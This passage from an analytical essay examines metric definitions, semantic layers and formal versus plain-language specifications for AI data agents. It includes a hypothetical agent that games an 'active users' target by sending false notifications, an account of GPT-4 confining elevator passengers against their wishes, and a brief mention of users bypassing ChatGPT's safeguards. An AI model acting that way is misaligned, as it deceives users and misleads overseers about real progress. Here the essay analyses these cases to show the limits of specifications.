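Each model tried each question three times, with and without the ability to run code. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 18 of 24 attempts without code and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra was right in 13 without code and 12 with it. None of the other four models was right in more than 6 attempts in either setting.

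The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts at one task that resembles writing a metric definition. An old report listed a salesperson's deals and the amount the company expected from each, but not the rules behind those amounts. The agent had to infer the rules and apply them to current data. This is good evidence that current models can recover an unwritten formula from examples.

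Three questions asked which of several similar records the company relied on. In one, two sales systems listed different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one system named the other as the official record. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts, but GPT-6 Astra did so in only one. The other two questions had no such label, and both models failed every attempt. In one, a customer had received three renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. In the other, a new project plan had replaced an old one that was no longer updated. Across all agents, only one of 72 attempts at these two questions was correct. The leading models made fewer searches on them than on any other question and never declined to answer, so their failures were silent errors.

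These results come from one invented company, and nobody tested how well people would do. The evidence was in the data and a more careful model could find it, so the failures don't prove that written definitions will always be necessary. But they show that a strong model may stop at the first plausible record, as a new employee might.

### Will better models make definitions unnecessary?

The view that definitions are needed only until models improve is partly right. Anthropic regularly removes instructions from its skills when a new model no longer makes the mistakes they were meant to prevent. It also warns that companies often build elaborate systems around weaknesses that later models don't have. Warnings about fan-out, explanations of column codes and lists of joins seem likely to shrink too, since a capable agent can check them against the data.

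The rule that revenue leaves out unshipped orders, however, is the shop's decision. A very capable model could argue that a different definition suits the shop better, but using that definition would give the wrong number if the shop hadn't adopted it. If the owner let the model choose, its choice would become the definition because the owner had accepted it, and employees would still need a record of it.

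Even a convention that a model can discover may be worth storing. If the agent works out the meaning of revenue again for every question, it repeats the same search and may reach different conclusions on different days. In the test by Koutras and colleagues, stored descriptions reduced token use by up to 31% without changing accuracy. The finance department can also read and correct a written definition, which it can't do with an inference that the agent discards after each question.

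Nobody seems to have tested these newest models with and without human-approved definitions. Gruenbaum and colleagues propose such an experiment, in which the same agents would answer the same questions with a written store of facts that employees know. To distinguish discovering a convention from deciding on one, the questions would need to include some conventions that the data reveals and others that it leaves open. Better models should need less help with the first group, but the second should remain as hard as before.

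## Who decides what a term means, and how are definitions kept current?

In companies that describe their practice in detail, a named team decides what each metric means, and other people review any change. This keeps definitions consistent, but there is little evidence on how often approved definitions are wrong or out of date. When two departments use one term to mean different things, giving each meaning its own name is usually safer than making both share a definition.

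According to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, a semantic layer consists largely of decisions that a senior analyst would otherwise make from memory, one question at a time. The layer applies those decisions to everyone, so it matters more who makes them.

### The life of a metric at Lyft

The ride-hailing company Lyft has published one of the clearest accounts of this process. Channe and Mirchandani (2026), in *Metric Semantic Layer*, use the example of Rides Completed, which counts rides that ended with a drop-off. A metric like this goes through five stages:

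1. A team proposes it. Lyft accepts only metrics with at least two distinct uses, because more specialised ones create more work than they are worth.
2. Two teams become its owners. The business owner writes the definition in plain English and SQL, decides which dimensions and time periods it supports, and gets stakeholders' approval. The operational owner checks the quality of the underlying tables and fixes problems with the data.
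3. The definition goes into a text file in a versioned software package.
4. Lyft periodically installs the latest version of the package in every application that uses it, including dashboards and forecasting models. AI agents can look up the same definitions.
5. Both owners must approve any later change. The business owner also rechecks the definition on a fixed schedule.

The owners are always teams, so a metric doesn't lose its owner when somebody leaves. Requiring approval from both the business owner and the operational owner also combines their knowledge. For example, if the business owner wants to exclude refunded rides, the operational owner may know that refunds reach the table a day late, which would make each day's first figure too high.

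dbt Labs gives an argument for leaving definitions to the central data team, which already builds the tables and manages access to them. But that team may not know which customers the finance department has to count. Lyft's division of responsibility deals with this by putting people who know the business in charge of the meaning and engineers in charge of the data.

Channe and Mirchandani write that agents answer more accurately with these definitions, but they give no figures. They also don't explain how Lyft retires a metric. GitLab, whose customers can run its software on their own servers, has published rules for the usage metrics that those servers report. GitLab's *Metric lifecycle* requires a new metric for any change that could produce a different value, because servers running older versions will keep reporting the old one. When GitLab removes a metric, it keeps the definition,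 marks it "removed" and records when and why. Under an older version of the rules, *Service Ping metric lifecycle*, metrics unused for six months also went back to their owners for review.

Lyft's approach gets a new definition to everyone quickly, but if someone recalculates last year's figures with it, the results may no longer match last year's reports. GitLab's approach keeps old and new figures apart but leaves more metrics to choose from, so an agent needs to see which ones are no longer in use.

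### What does WHOOP's account show?

WHOOP, which makes health trackers, connected AI agents to tables it considered well governed, but the agents still made things up and their metrics didn't always match. According to dbt Labs' *How WHOOP gives AI the business context to deliver trusted answers*, the company then built a tool that turns definitions stored next to its table code into Snowflake semantic views.

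An analyst can now change a table and its metrics in a single pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can review before it takes effect. The tool can run more than 100 checks on the result. These checks can catch a formula that refers to a deleted column, but not a valid formula that calculates the wrong quantity.

WHOOP reports more than 80 semantic views across five teams, more than 50 users and about 1,800 queries in four months. It also says some analyses that took days or weeks now take about 30 minutes. The queries average about 15 a day, or roughly two per user each week, which is regular but fairly light use.

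None of these figures measures whether the answers were correct. The closest thing to a test was a conference demonstration in which an analyst asked which customers had generated the most revenue, and the semantic view returned the same result as the original SQL query. The presenters chose that single question, and an analyst rather than an agent selected the metric. dbt Labs sells software that WHOOP uses, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

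### Finance and product both need "active customer"

Suppose a software company has 1,000 customers with paid contracts, and 700 of them used the product last month. Another 200 people used it that month on a free trial. Finance counts contracts and reports 1,000 active customers, while the product team counts everyone who used the product and reports 900. Both counts are reasonable, because finance wants to forecast income and the product team wants to know whether people find the product useful.

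Uber describes how one team defined "completed trips" for daily dashboards covering the past 18 months, while another defined it for services that needed current data. Each definition was valid for its team, but they drew on different storage systems, which made it hard to check whether they agreed.

A company can deal with such a conflict in three ways:

| Arrangement | Answer to "How many active customers do we have?" | Main risk |
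|---|---|---|
| One enforced definition | 1,000 for everyone | The product team can't use the number and keeps its own count elsewhere |
| Two named metrics, such as "contracted customers" and "monthly users" | The agent asks which one, or gives both | Users have to answer more questions |
| One name that each team defines for itself | 1,000 for finance, 900 for product | People compare the numbers without realising that they measure different things |

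The last arrangement is convenient until a question involves both teams. If revenue was $90,000 last month, revenue per active customer is $90 under finance's definition and $100 under the product team's. An agent preparing a report for the chief executive belongs to neither team, so it has no obvious way to choose between the definitions.

When two teams define a term differently, two separately named metrics are usually the best choice, because readers can see from the name what the number means. A single definition makes more sense for a figure the company publishes. Each team's own definition can work within that team, provided every answer is labeled with the definition it uses.

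Metric names help only if there aren't too many of them. Uber found that a popular metric could have 10 or even 100 variants, some with names that didn't reveal their filters. A rule like Lyft's, which requires a metric to have at least two uses, can limit the number of variants.

### How does one wrong definition spread?

Suppose somebody accidentally deletes the refund condition from the shop's net revenue metric. The total rises from $770 to $850, and every dashboard and agent that uses the metric now reports $850.

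A mistake in a shared definition is harder to notice because every report that uses the definition repeats it. If analysts each used their own definitions, one might get the right total while another didn't, and the difference would alert them to the problem. A company can catch some of these mistakes by comparing important metrics with separately calculated totals, such as the revenue in its monthly accounts.

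William Tsu, an engineer at WHOOP, warns that the effects of one bad metric "can quickly cascade to thousands" of wrong answers. At WHOOP's rate of 15 queries a day, a fault affecting a third of them would produce about 150 wrong answers in a month. Reaching thousands would take longer or require much heavier use, and heavier use is plausible if agents run queries all day. A correction to a shared definition also reaches everyone, but it can't undo decisions people have already made.

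### What happens to old queries when a definition changes?

A compiled layer writes new SQL for each request, so it uses the current definition, but saved queries and copied SQL may keep the old one. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why an outdated definition can be hard to notice.

Suppose a company used to subtract refunds in the month it paid them and now subtracts them in the month of the sale. A query that follows the old rule still returns the correct number until a customer gets a refund in a later month than the sale.

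Zhu and colleagues ran old queries on 38 invented sets of transactions and compared the results with the new definitions:

| What changed in the definition | Sets on which the old query was wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether amounts include tax | 20 of 38 |
| Whether to count sales or payments received | 15 of 38 |
| Which month a refund belongs to | 11 of 38 |
| Which order statuses count | 3 of 38 |
| Which date sets the exchange rate | 3 of 38 |
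| Only the description | 0 of 38 |

Many of these sets were designed to expose such differences, so the table doesn't show how often old queries fail in practice. But it does suggest that a change to order statuses or exchange rates is easier to miss than a change to tax.

They also tested queries written by two small language models. In 144 cases, the query didn't follow its definition, but in 63 of those it still returned the correct number on the current data, so checking that number caught only 81 of the errors. Running each query on eight sets of transactions, chosen to test the rules in the definition, caught 137. This procedure rejected none of the 36 queries that matched their definitions on every available set.

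Asking a language model to review the queries worked less well than testing them on eight sets of transactions. In an earlier round with 104 incorrect queries and 33 apparently correct ones, two models rejected nearly all of them. With better instructions, one model wrongly rejected only one query but caught 68 of the incorrect ones. The transaction test caught 101 and wrongly rejected none.

These results are better evidence for the testing method than for how much damage a new definition does. Many of the old queries were already wrong under the old definition because the small models had made other mistakes. More capable models would probably write better queries and review them more accurately.

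A saved query may use an old definition on purpose. For example, an auditor may need last year's revenue calculated under last year's rules. A company should therefore record which version of a definition each saved query uses, so that it can update some queries and leave others alone.

### Notes that depend on a definition without mentioning it

Agents also save notes in ordinary language, which are harder to update than queries. Suppose the shop's net revenue metric originally included refunded orders and returned $850. The owner wanted refunds subtracted in a monthly report, so an agent saved the note "subtract refunds for the owner's report" and correctly reported $770.

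The shop later changes the metric to leave out refunded orders. The metric now returns $770, but the agent follows its note, subtracts the $80 refund again and reports $690. The new definition is correct, but it made the note out of date. Software that tracks which formulas use the metric wouldn't find the note, because nothing links the note to the metric.

Patel and colleagues call the task of keeping such knowledge correct and up to date "semantic consistency". Databases have long had methods for keeping copies of a record the same, but semantic consistency would require software to work out which sentences a change in meaning has made false, even when no record shows that they depend on that meaning.

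A term's definition may differ between groups. Patel and colleagues expect agents to hold personal, team and company-wide knowledge, along with outside material such as regulatory guidance. When a definition changes, the system has to determine who should receive the update and whether conflicting versions should coexist.

Updates could follow one of three policies. For regulatory reports, a company could require every agent to have the latest approved definitions before it starts. For less important work, updates could spread gradually. Or an agent could recheck its note on a definition only when it is about to use it, which avoids rechecking notes that nobody needs.

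A system could repair outdated notes one at a time or regenerate all of them from the company's data and documents. Regeneration would probably remove the refund note, but it could also lose a decision recorded only in the notes, such as which meaning of "active customer" the board prefers. Patel and colleagues propose these ideas but don't test them. Outdated notes can become a serious problem within weeks, as Anthropic found when nobody actively maintained its agent's documentation.

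### How much work do definitions take?

Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Production*, give one of the few estimates of how long it takes to prepare a database. In their experience at Kensho, which runs a service for querying financial data, an expert needs about a week to prepare a moderately complex database and two to three weeks for a complex one. Adding an example for a new type of question takes about 30 minutes.

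The experts write table descriptions, rules and 15 to 30 sample queries, which together serve some of the functions of a semantic layer. For one database, they also cut a list of 11,412 financial items to about 2,500 that people commonly use. After weeks of this expert work, the system answered 69% of questions correctly on one database and 65% on another.

Maintenance adds to the cost. In *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024), an interview study of software teams, one interviewee complained that repairing a broken metric required a developer at about €1,200 a day. The study concerned measures of product use, which can break when the product or its interface changes. The figure comes from one interview and may not be typical.

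Neither source counts the time that departments spend agreeing on a meaning.

### Can a shared format help?

A company that uses several data products may have to write the same definition in each. Apache Ossie, formerly Open Semantic Interchange, is an open specification for files that carry definitions between products. According to the project's proposal to the Apache Software Foundation, Snowflake, Salesforce, dbt Labs and other companies launched it in September 2025 and released the first specification, version 0.1, in January 2026. It entered the Apache Incubator, a programme for new open-source projects, in June 2026 (Apache Software Foundation, *Apache Ossie (Incubating)*, 2026).

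Lightdash, a reporting-tool company that is adding support for Ossie, lists what the format covers:

| Part | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Datasets | The tables that people can query |
| Relationships | How those tables connect |
| Fields | The dimensions in each table |
| Metrics | The formulas for business quantities |
| AI context | Descriptions and business meanings that help an agent |
| Custom extensions | Details that only one product uses |

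The sample file on Apache Ossie's website defines total revenue as the sum of all order amounts. A company that leaves out refunds could write a different formula in the same format, and both files would be valid.

Suppose the shop buys a competitor, and each company has an Ossie file with a metric called total_revenue. An agent can compare the formulas and find that one excludes refunds and the other doesn't. That is an advantage over two columns with the same name and no explanation, but someone still has to choose a formula before the merged company can report one total.

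Ossie's members seem to recognise that agreeing on meanings is a separate task. In June 2026, a working group of banks, insurers and other financial companies held its first formal meeting to deal with their differences in terminology. The project's voting procedure for changes to the specification settles how a file expresses a metric, not what any company means by revenue. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish the version of a file format from the version of a metric, because a company can change either one without changing the other.

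Under the proposal, products would exchange definitions "without loss of meaning", but current software doesn't achieve this. Prologika's *Open Semantic Interchange (OSI) Reloaded* (2026), by a consultancy that works with Microsoft's data products, reports that only tables and relationships carry over from Microsoft Fabric's semantic models, which can contain much more. According to dbt Labs' *Apache Ossie semantic layer documents*, dbt drops metrics of types it doesn't support and continues with the rest of the file. It writes a warning to the command line and a log. An engineer may notice the warning there, but a manager who later asks an agent for the missing metric probably won't see it.

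## Is an explicit vocabulary a better way to state intent than natural language?

An explicit vocabulary is usually better for saying what to count, as long as someone has the authority to decide what each term means. It works less well for telling an agent what to achieve, because a definition can specify a measurement exactly without stating its purpose. Instructions in ordinary language can state the purpose, but different language models often interpret the same instructions in different ways.

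### Dijkstra's argument for formal languages

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra disputed that computers would be easier to use if people could instruct them in their native languages. He argued that the few simple rules a formal text must follow exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. Programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages, where machine code would have produced wrong answers. Dijkstra complained that some people found the error messages more annoying than the wrong answers, which in a data agent would mean preferring silent errors to refusals.

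He also doubted that ordinary language would save work. Communication between a person and a machine takes effort, so moving part of a task to the machine can leave both with more to do. A manager who has to answer four clarifying questions about "revenue" might have finished sooner by picking a metric from a list.

Dijkstra was wrong to suspect that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to build. AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). But Ammann, who directs the programme, adds that people's ability to check the software hasn't kept pace, and Dijkstra worried mainly about undetected mistakes.

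A formal language doesn't by itself settle what "revenue" means, though. SQL is formal, and all three of the shop's revenue queries are valid. The intended meaning is lost before the SQL is written, when a person or a model decides which query the word stands for. A semantic layer helps because it ties the company's word to one formula.

In an earlier comment on programming languages that resembled plain English, Dijkstra warned that a reviewer who understands the problem but not programming will probably approve a program because they recognise the words. Similarly, a manager who sees "net revenue" at the top of a report may never look at the formula, and dbt Labs' sample metric with the mismatched label shows how much a metric's name can differ from what its formula calculates.

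### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the case for formal specification from programs to AI systems that act in the world. They point out that testing can find unsafe behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose to combine three components, each of which has a rough counterpart in a data agent:

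| Component | What it does | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | Metric definitions and access rules |
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's actions | The database |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or limits the probability that it doesn't | The validator |

One of the simpler examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. A proof would cover every permitted input, not only the ones somebody tested.

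The second row of the table is where the comparison is weakest. A validator can read a query and compare it with the definitions without predicting anything. To verify an action, software needs a prediction of what the action will do, and predictions can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability of at least

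(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the guarantee for a long task can be weak even when the model is almost always right.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann, one of the paper's authors, argues that an explicit specification has advantages even when imperfect. Different people can audit it, developers can keep it under version control, and AI tools can search it for gaps by generating counterexamples. Rules in plain English share most of these advantages. OpenAI, for example, publishes the rules for its models, so anyone can read them, dispute them or compare versions. But plain English has no program that applies a rule the same way every time. How much that matters depends on how differently models apply written rules.

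### How often do models read the same rule differently?

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document that describes in ordinary language how the company's models should behave. They then asked whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48% of the responses, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each found problems with about 36%.

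| Judges | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 68% |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The judges objected to 40% of responses on average, so two judges who each objected at random that often would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The actual average was 72%. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the two:

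κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

The judges' kappa was below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 approved the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as breaking the rule about factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. The Model Spec didn't make clear whether a true but deliberately incomplete answer counts as accurate.

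Other problems came from conflicting rules. A request for risky information may have a legitimate purpose, so refusing it can break the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it can break a safety rule. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement among models helps locate such passages. Most of the judges objected to all five responses in 9.7% of the scenarios where OpenAI's five models differed most in their responses, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least.

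These rates overstate the disagreement in everyday use because the researchers had models write requests that force a choice between two values. The judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues used real conversations instead. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked five smaller, openly available models whether the responses complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to an ordinary response such as a pancake recipe.

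That measure is strict, since one dissenter out of five is enough to count as disagreement. Anthropic also wrote the rules for choosing the better of two responses, and He and colleagues may have made them harder to apply by turning them into requirements for a single response. It is easier to say which of two answers better supports freedom than whether one answer supports it enough.

### Did more precise wording help?

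He and colleagues tried two remedies, both with parallels in law. The first kept the rules unchanged but told the judges how to read them, such as narrowly by their exact words or broadly by their apparent purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Most instructions reduced the disagreement, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

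The second remedy was to reword the rules. Here a single model judged each conversation 12 times, following a different reading instruction each time. A second model proposed new wordings, and software selected those that brought the 12 verdicts closer together. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of readings that lead to verdict y. If all 12 readings agree, D is 0. If they split six to six, it is 1, and a single dissenter gives 0.41.

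They then tested the new wordings on 5,000 other conversations:

| Original rule: a response must… | Reworded rule: a response must… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
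| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small wording changes removed most of the disagreement. But all 12 readings came from one model, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree on the new rules.

The first rule also became easier to apply partly because it now requires less. A neutral account of the slave trade doesn't promote slavery, so it satisfies the new version, but it may not "discourage and oppose" slavery as the old one required. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. But the new version is weaker for someone who wanted models to speak out against slavery, and the entropy score doesn't measure that. He et al. acknowledge that consistent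 judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. The same is true of metrics, since every report can show $1,000 when the shop means $770.

### How much would people have to write down?

The Cyc project is the best-known attempt to state human knowledge in a formal language. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give machines common sense. Cyc contains an ontology in Gruber's sense that covers everyday life as a whole. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what the staff had to enter, such as the fact that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Books seldom mention such facts because their readers already know them.

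According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to accumulate about 30 million assertions, and the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Liu concludes that Cyc still shows no evidence of general intelligence. On these figures, each assertion cost less than $7, so the expense came from the number of assertions that common sense seems to require.

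Cyc did find commercial uses in narrower fields. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc's staff interviewed a customer's experts, read the customer's documents and added what they learned to the system. In work for financial firms, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other.

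Although Cyc's history is a strong argument against formalising everything, it is a weak one against defining metrics, because even Airbnb's 12,000 metrics are few compared with Cyc's 30 million assertions. Language models have also learned much of the common sense that Cyc's staff entered by hand, so a company needs to write down only its own conventions.

### Cases that no definition foresees

Even a small vocabulary has to be applied to cases its authors didn't expect. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of language. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but people could argue about whether it covers a motorized toy car, and a longer definition of "vehicle" would only move the argument to other cases.

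The shop could face the same difficulty. Its net revenue counts shipped orders, but one day it may send half of an order and keep the rest until new stock arrives. The formula will still return a number, which will depend on how the software fills in the "shipped" column. In this case the remedy is simple, because the finance department can decide how to treat partial shipments and somebody can update the definition.

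"Harm" is much harder to define. Suppose a developer wants a guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and that people disagree about borderline cases even when they know the facts. The developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

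Engineers can sometimes avoid defining the hardest term. For example, they can't formally define a pedestrian as seen through a self-driving car's camera, but they can still specify that the car as a whole must not hit anyone.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a developer who proves a system is safe according to a specification and a world model still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows.

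Ammann replies that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that stating them openly lets people check them. A model can also be conservative instead of exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, software could block any sequence encoding a protein that might let the virus enter a human cell. It would not need to simulate a human body. Ammann acknowledges that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Semantic layers involve the same trade-off, since a system that answers only when the answer is certain will refuse some legitimate questions.

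People can criticise an assumption more easily once it is written down, but a proof doesn't make the assumption true. In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration, partly because results come faster in information technology. It is also much easier to specify a correct firewall than harmless advice.

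### Three steps at which intent can be lost

When a person states an agent's goal as a metric, three things have to go right. The agent must choose the metric the person means, the metric's definition must match what the company means by the name, and a better value of the metric must bring the person closer to what they want. Semantic layers help with the first two.

Suppose a company has a budgeting app with 10,000 registered users. Its managers want more people to find the app useful, so they tell an agent to raise the number of active users. The semantic layer defines an active user as someone who opened the app at least once in the month. The app had 4,000 active users in October.

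In November the agent sends the other 6,000 people a notification that falsely says "You have an update". Of those people, 1,500 open the app, find nothing new and close it, while the original 4,000 use it as usual. The agent reports 5,500 active users, up 37.5%. The number of people who recorded any spending stays at 3,000, and 400 people switch off notifications.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
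| Choosing the term | Did the agent raise active users, and not some other metric? | Yes |
| Defining it | Does the formula count what the company calls an active user? | Yes |
| Choosing the goal | Do more active users mean that more people find the app useful? | Not when empty notifications cause the visits |

A validator would find no error in a number computed correctly from the wrong metric. GROUND's checks, for example, could confirm that a query followed the definition of a metric, but not that the metric was the one the user needed.

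Before November, active users was a sensible metric. People who opened the app without a prompt usually had a reason to, so the count gave a fair idea of how many found it useful. The notifications made the count unreliable for this purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy can track something hard to measure well under normal conditions, but stop tracking it once a system works to increase the proxy.

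The managers could tighten the definition to count only people who record some spending. The empty notifications would no longer work, but the agent might then ask people to tap a button that records a $0 purchase. The managers could also limit the number of notifications or track how many people switch them off, but a capable agent may find a new loophole after each change.

Ordinary language has an advantage here. If the managers had written "help more people keep track of their spending, and don't pester those who have lost interest", a capable model would probably have seen that an empty notification helps nobody. But it would be harder to judge whether the agent had obeyed, because one reminder a month may or may not count as pestering. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that two models could easily disagree about that.

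The managers therefore have good reason to use both. A sentence can state the purpose, a metric can measure progress, and code can enforce fixed limits such as one notification a week. Somebody still has to check periodically that the metric reflects the purpose. This arrangement is only plausible, since neither study of written rules tested anything like it.

### How far does the comparison with data queries go?

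Definitions work well for data queries because of conditions that many other tasks lack.

| | Query about a company's data | Open-ended action |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possibilities | The tables and columns that exist | Anything the agent's tools allow |
| What the terms describe | Things that software can count, such as orders | Often qualities such as harm or fairness |
| Who settles disputes | A department or an executive | Often nobody whom all sides accept |
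| Effect on what the metric measures | None | The action may change it |

He and colleagues describe a test that shows how quickly open-ended action leads to situations a rule doesn't cover. They had GPT-4 control an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It released them later, on the grounds that holding them any longer could do more harm than good. Someone writing rules for an elevator would be unlikely to anticipate this situation.

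Disputes about values are harder to settle than disputes about revenue. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI system and vote on them. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that nobody should train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A finance department can decide that revenue excludes refunds, and employees who disagree will still use the number, but a vote on social values doesn't settle the matter in the same way for the people who lose.

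Better tools for writing proofs won't remove this difficulty. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust in a system will depend more on its specification and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme's open questions include whose preferences a specification should reflect and how to combine them. Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious aim, a common formal language for uncertain knowledge, with the relational model of databases and the SQL that grew out of it. SQL gave companies an exact way to write queries, but their departments still disagreed about what revenue meant.

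An explicit vocabulary can suit some actions better than some queries. It suits an agent that refunds any order under $50 within 30 days of delivery, because the task is narrow, software can measure everything the rule mentions, and the shop's owner can settle disputes. "Which customers have we treated unfairly?" is only a query, but no formula can answer it until people agree on what counts as unfair.
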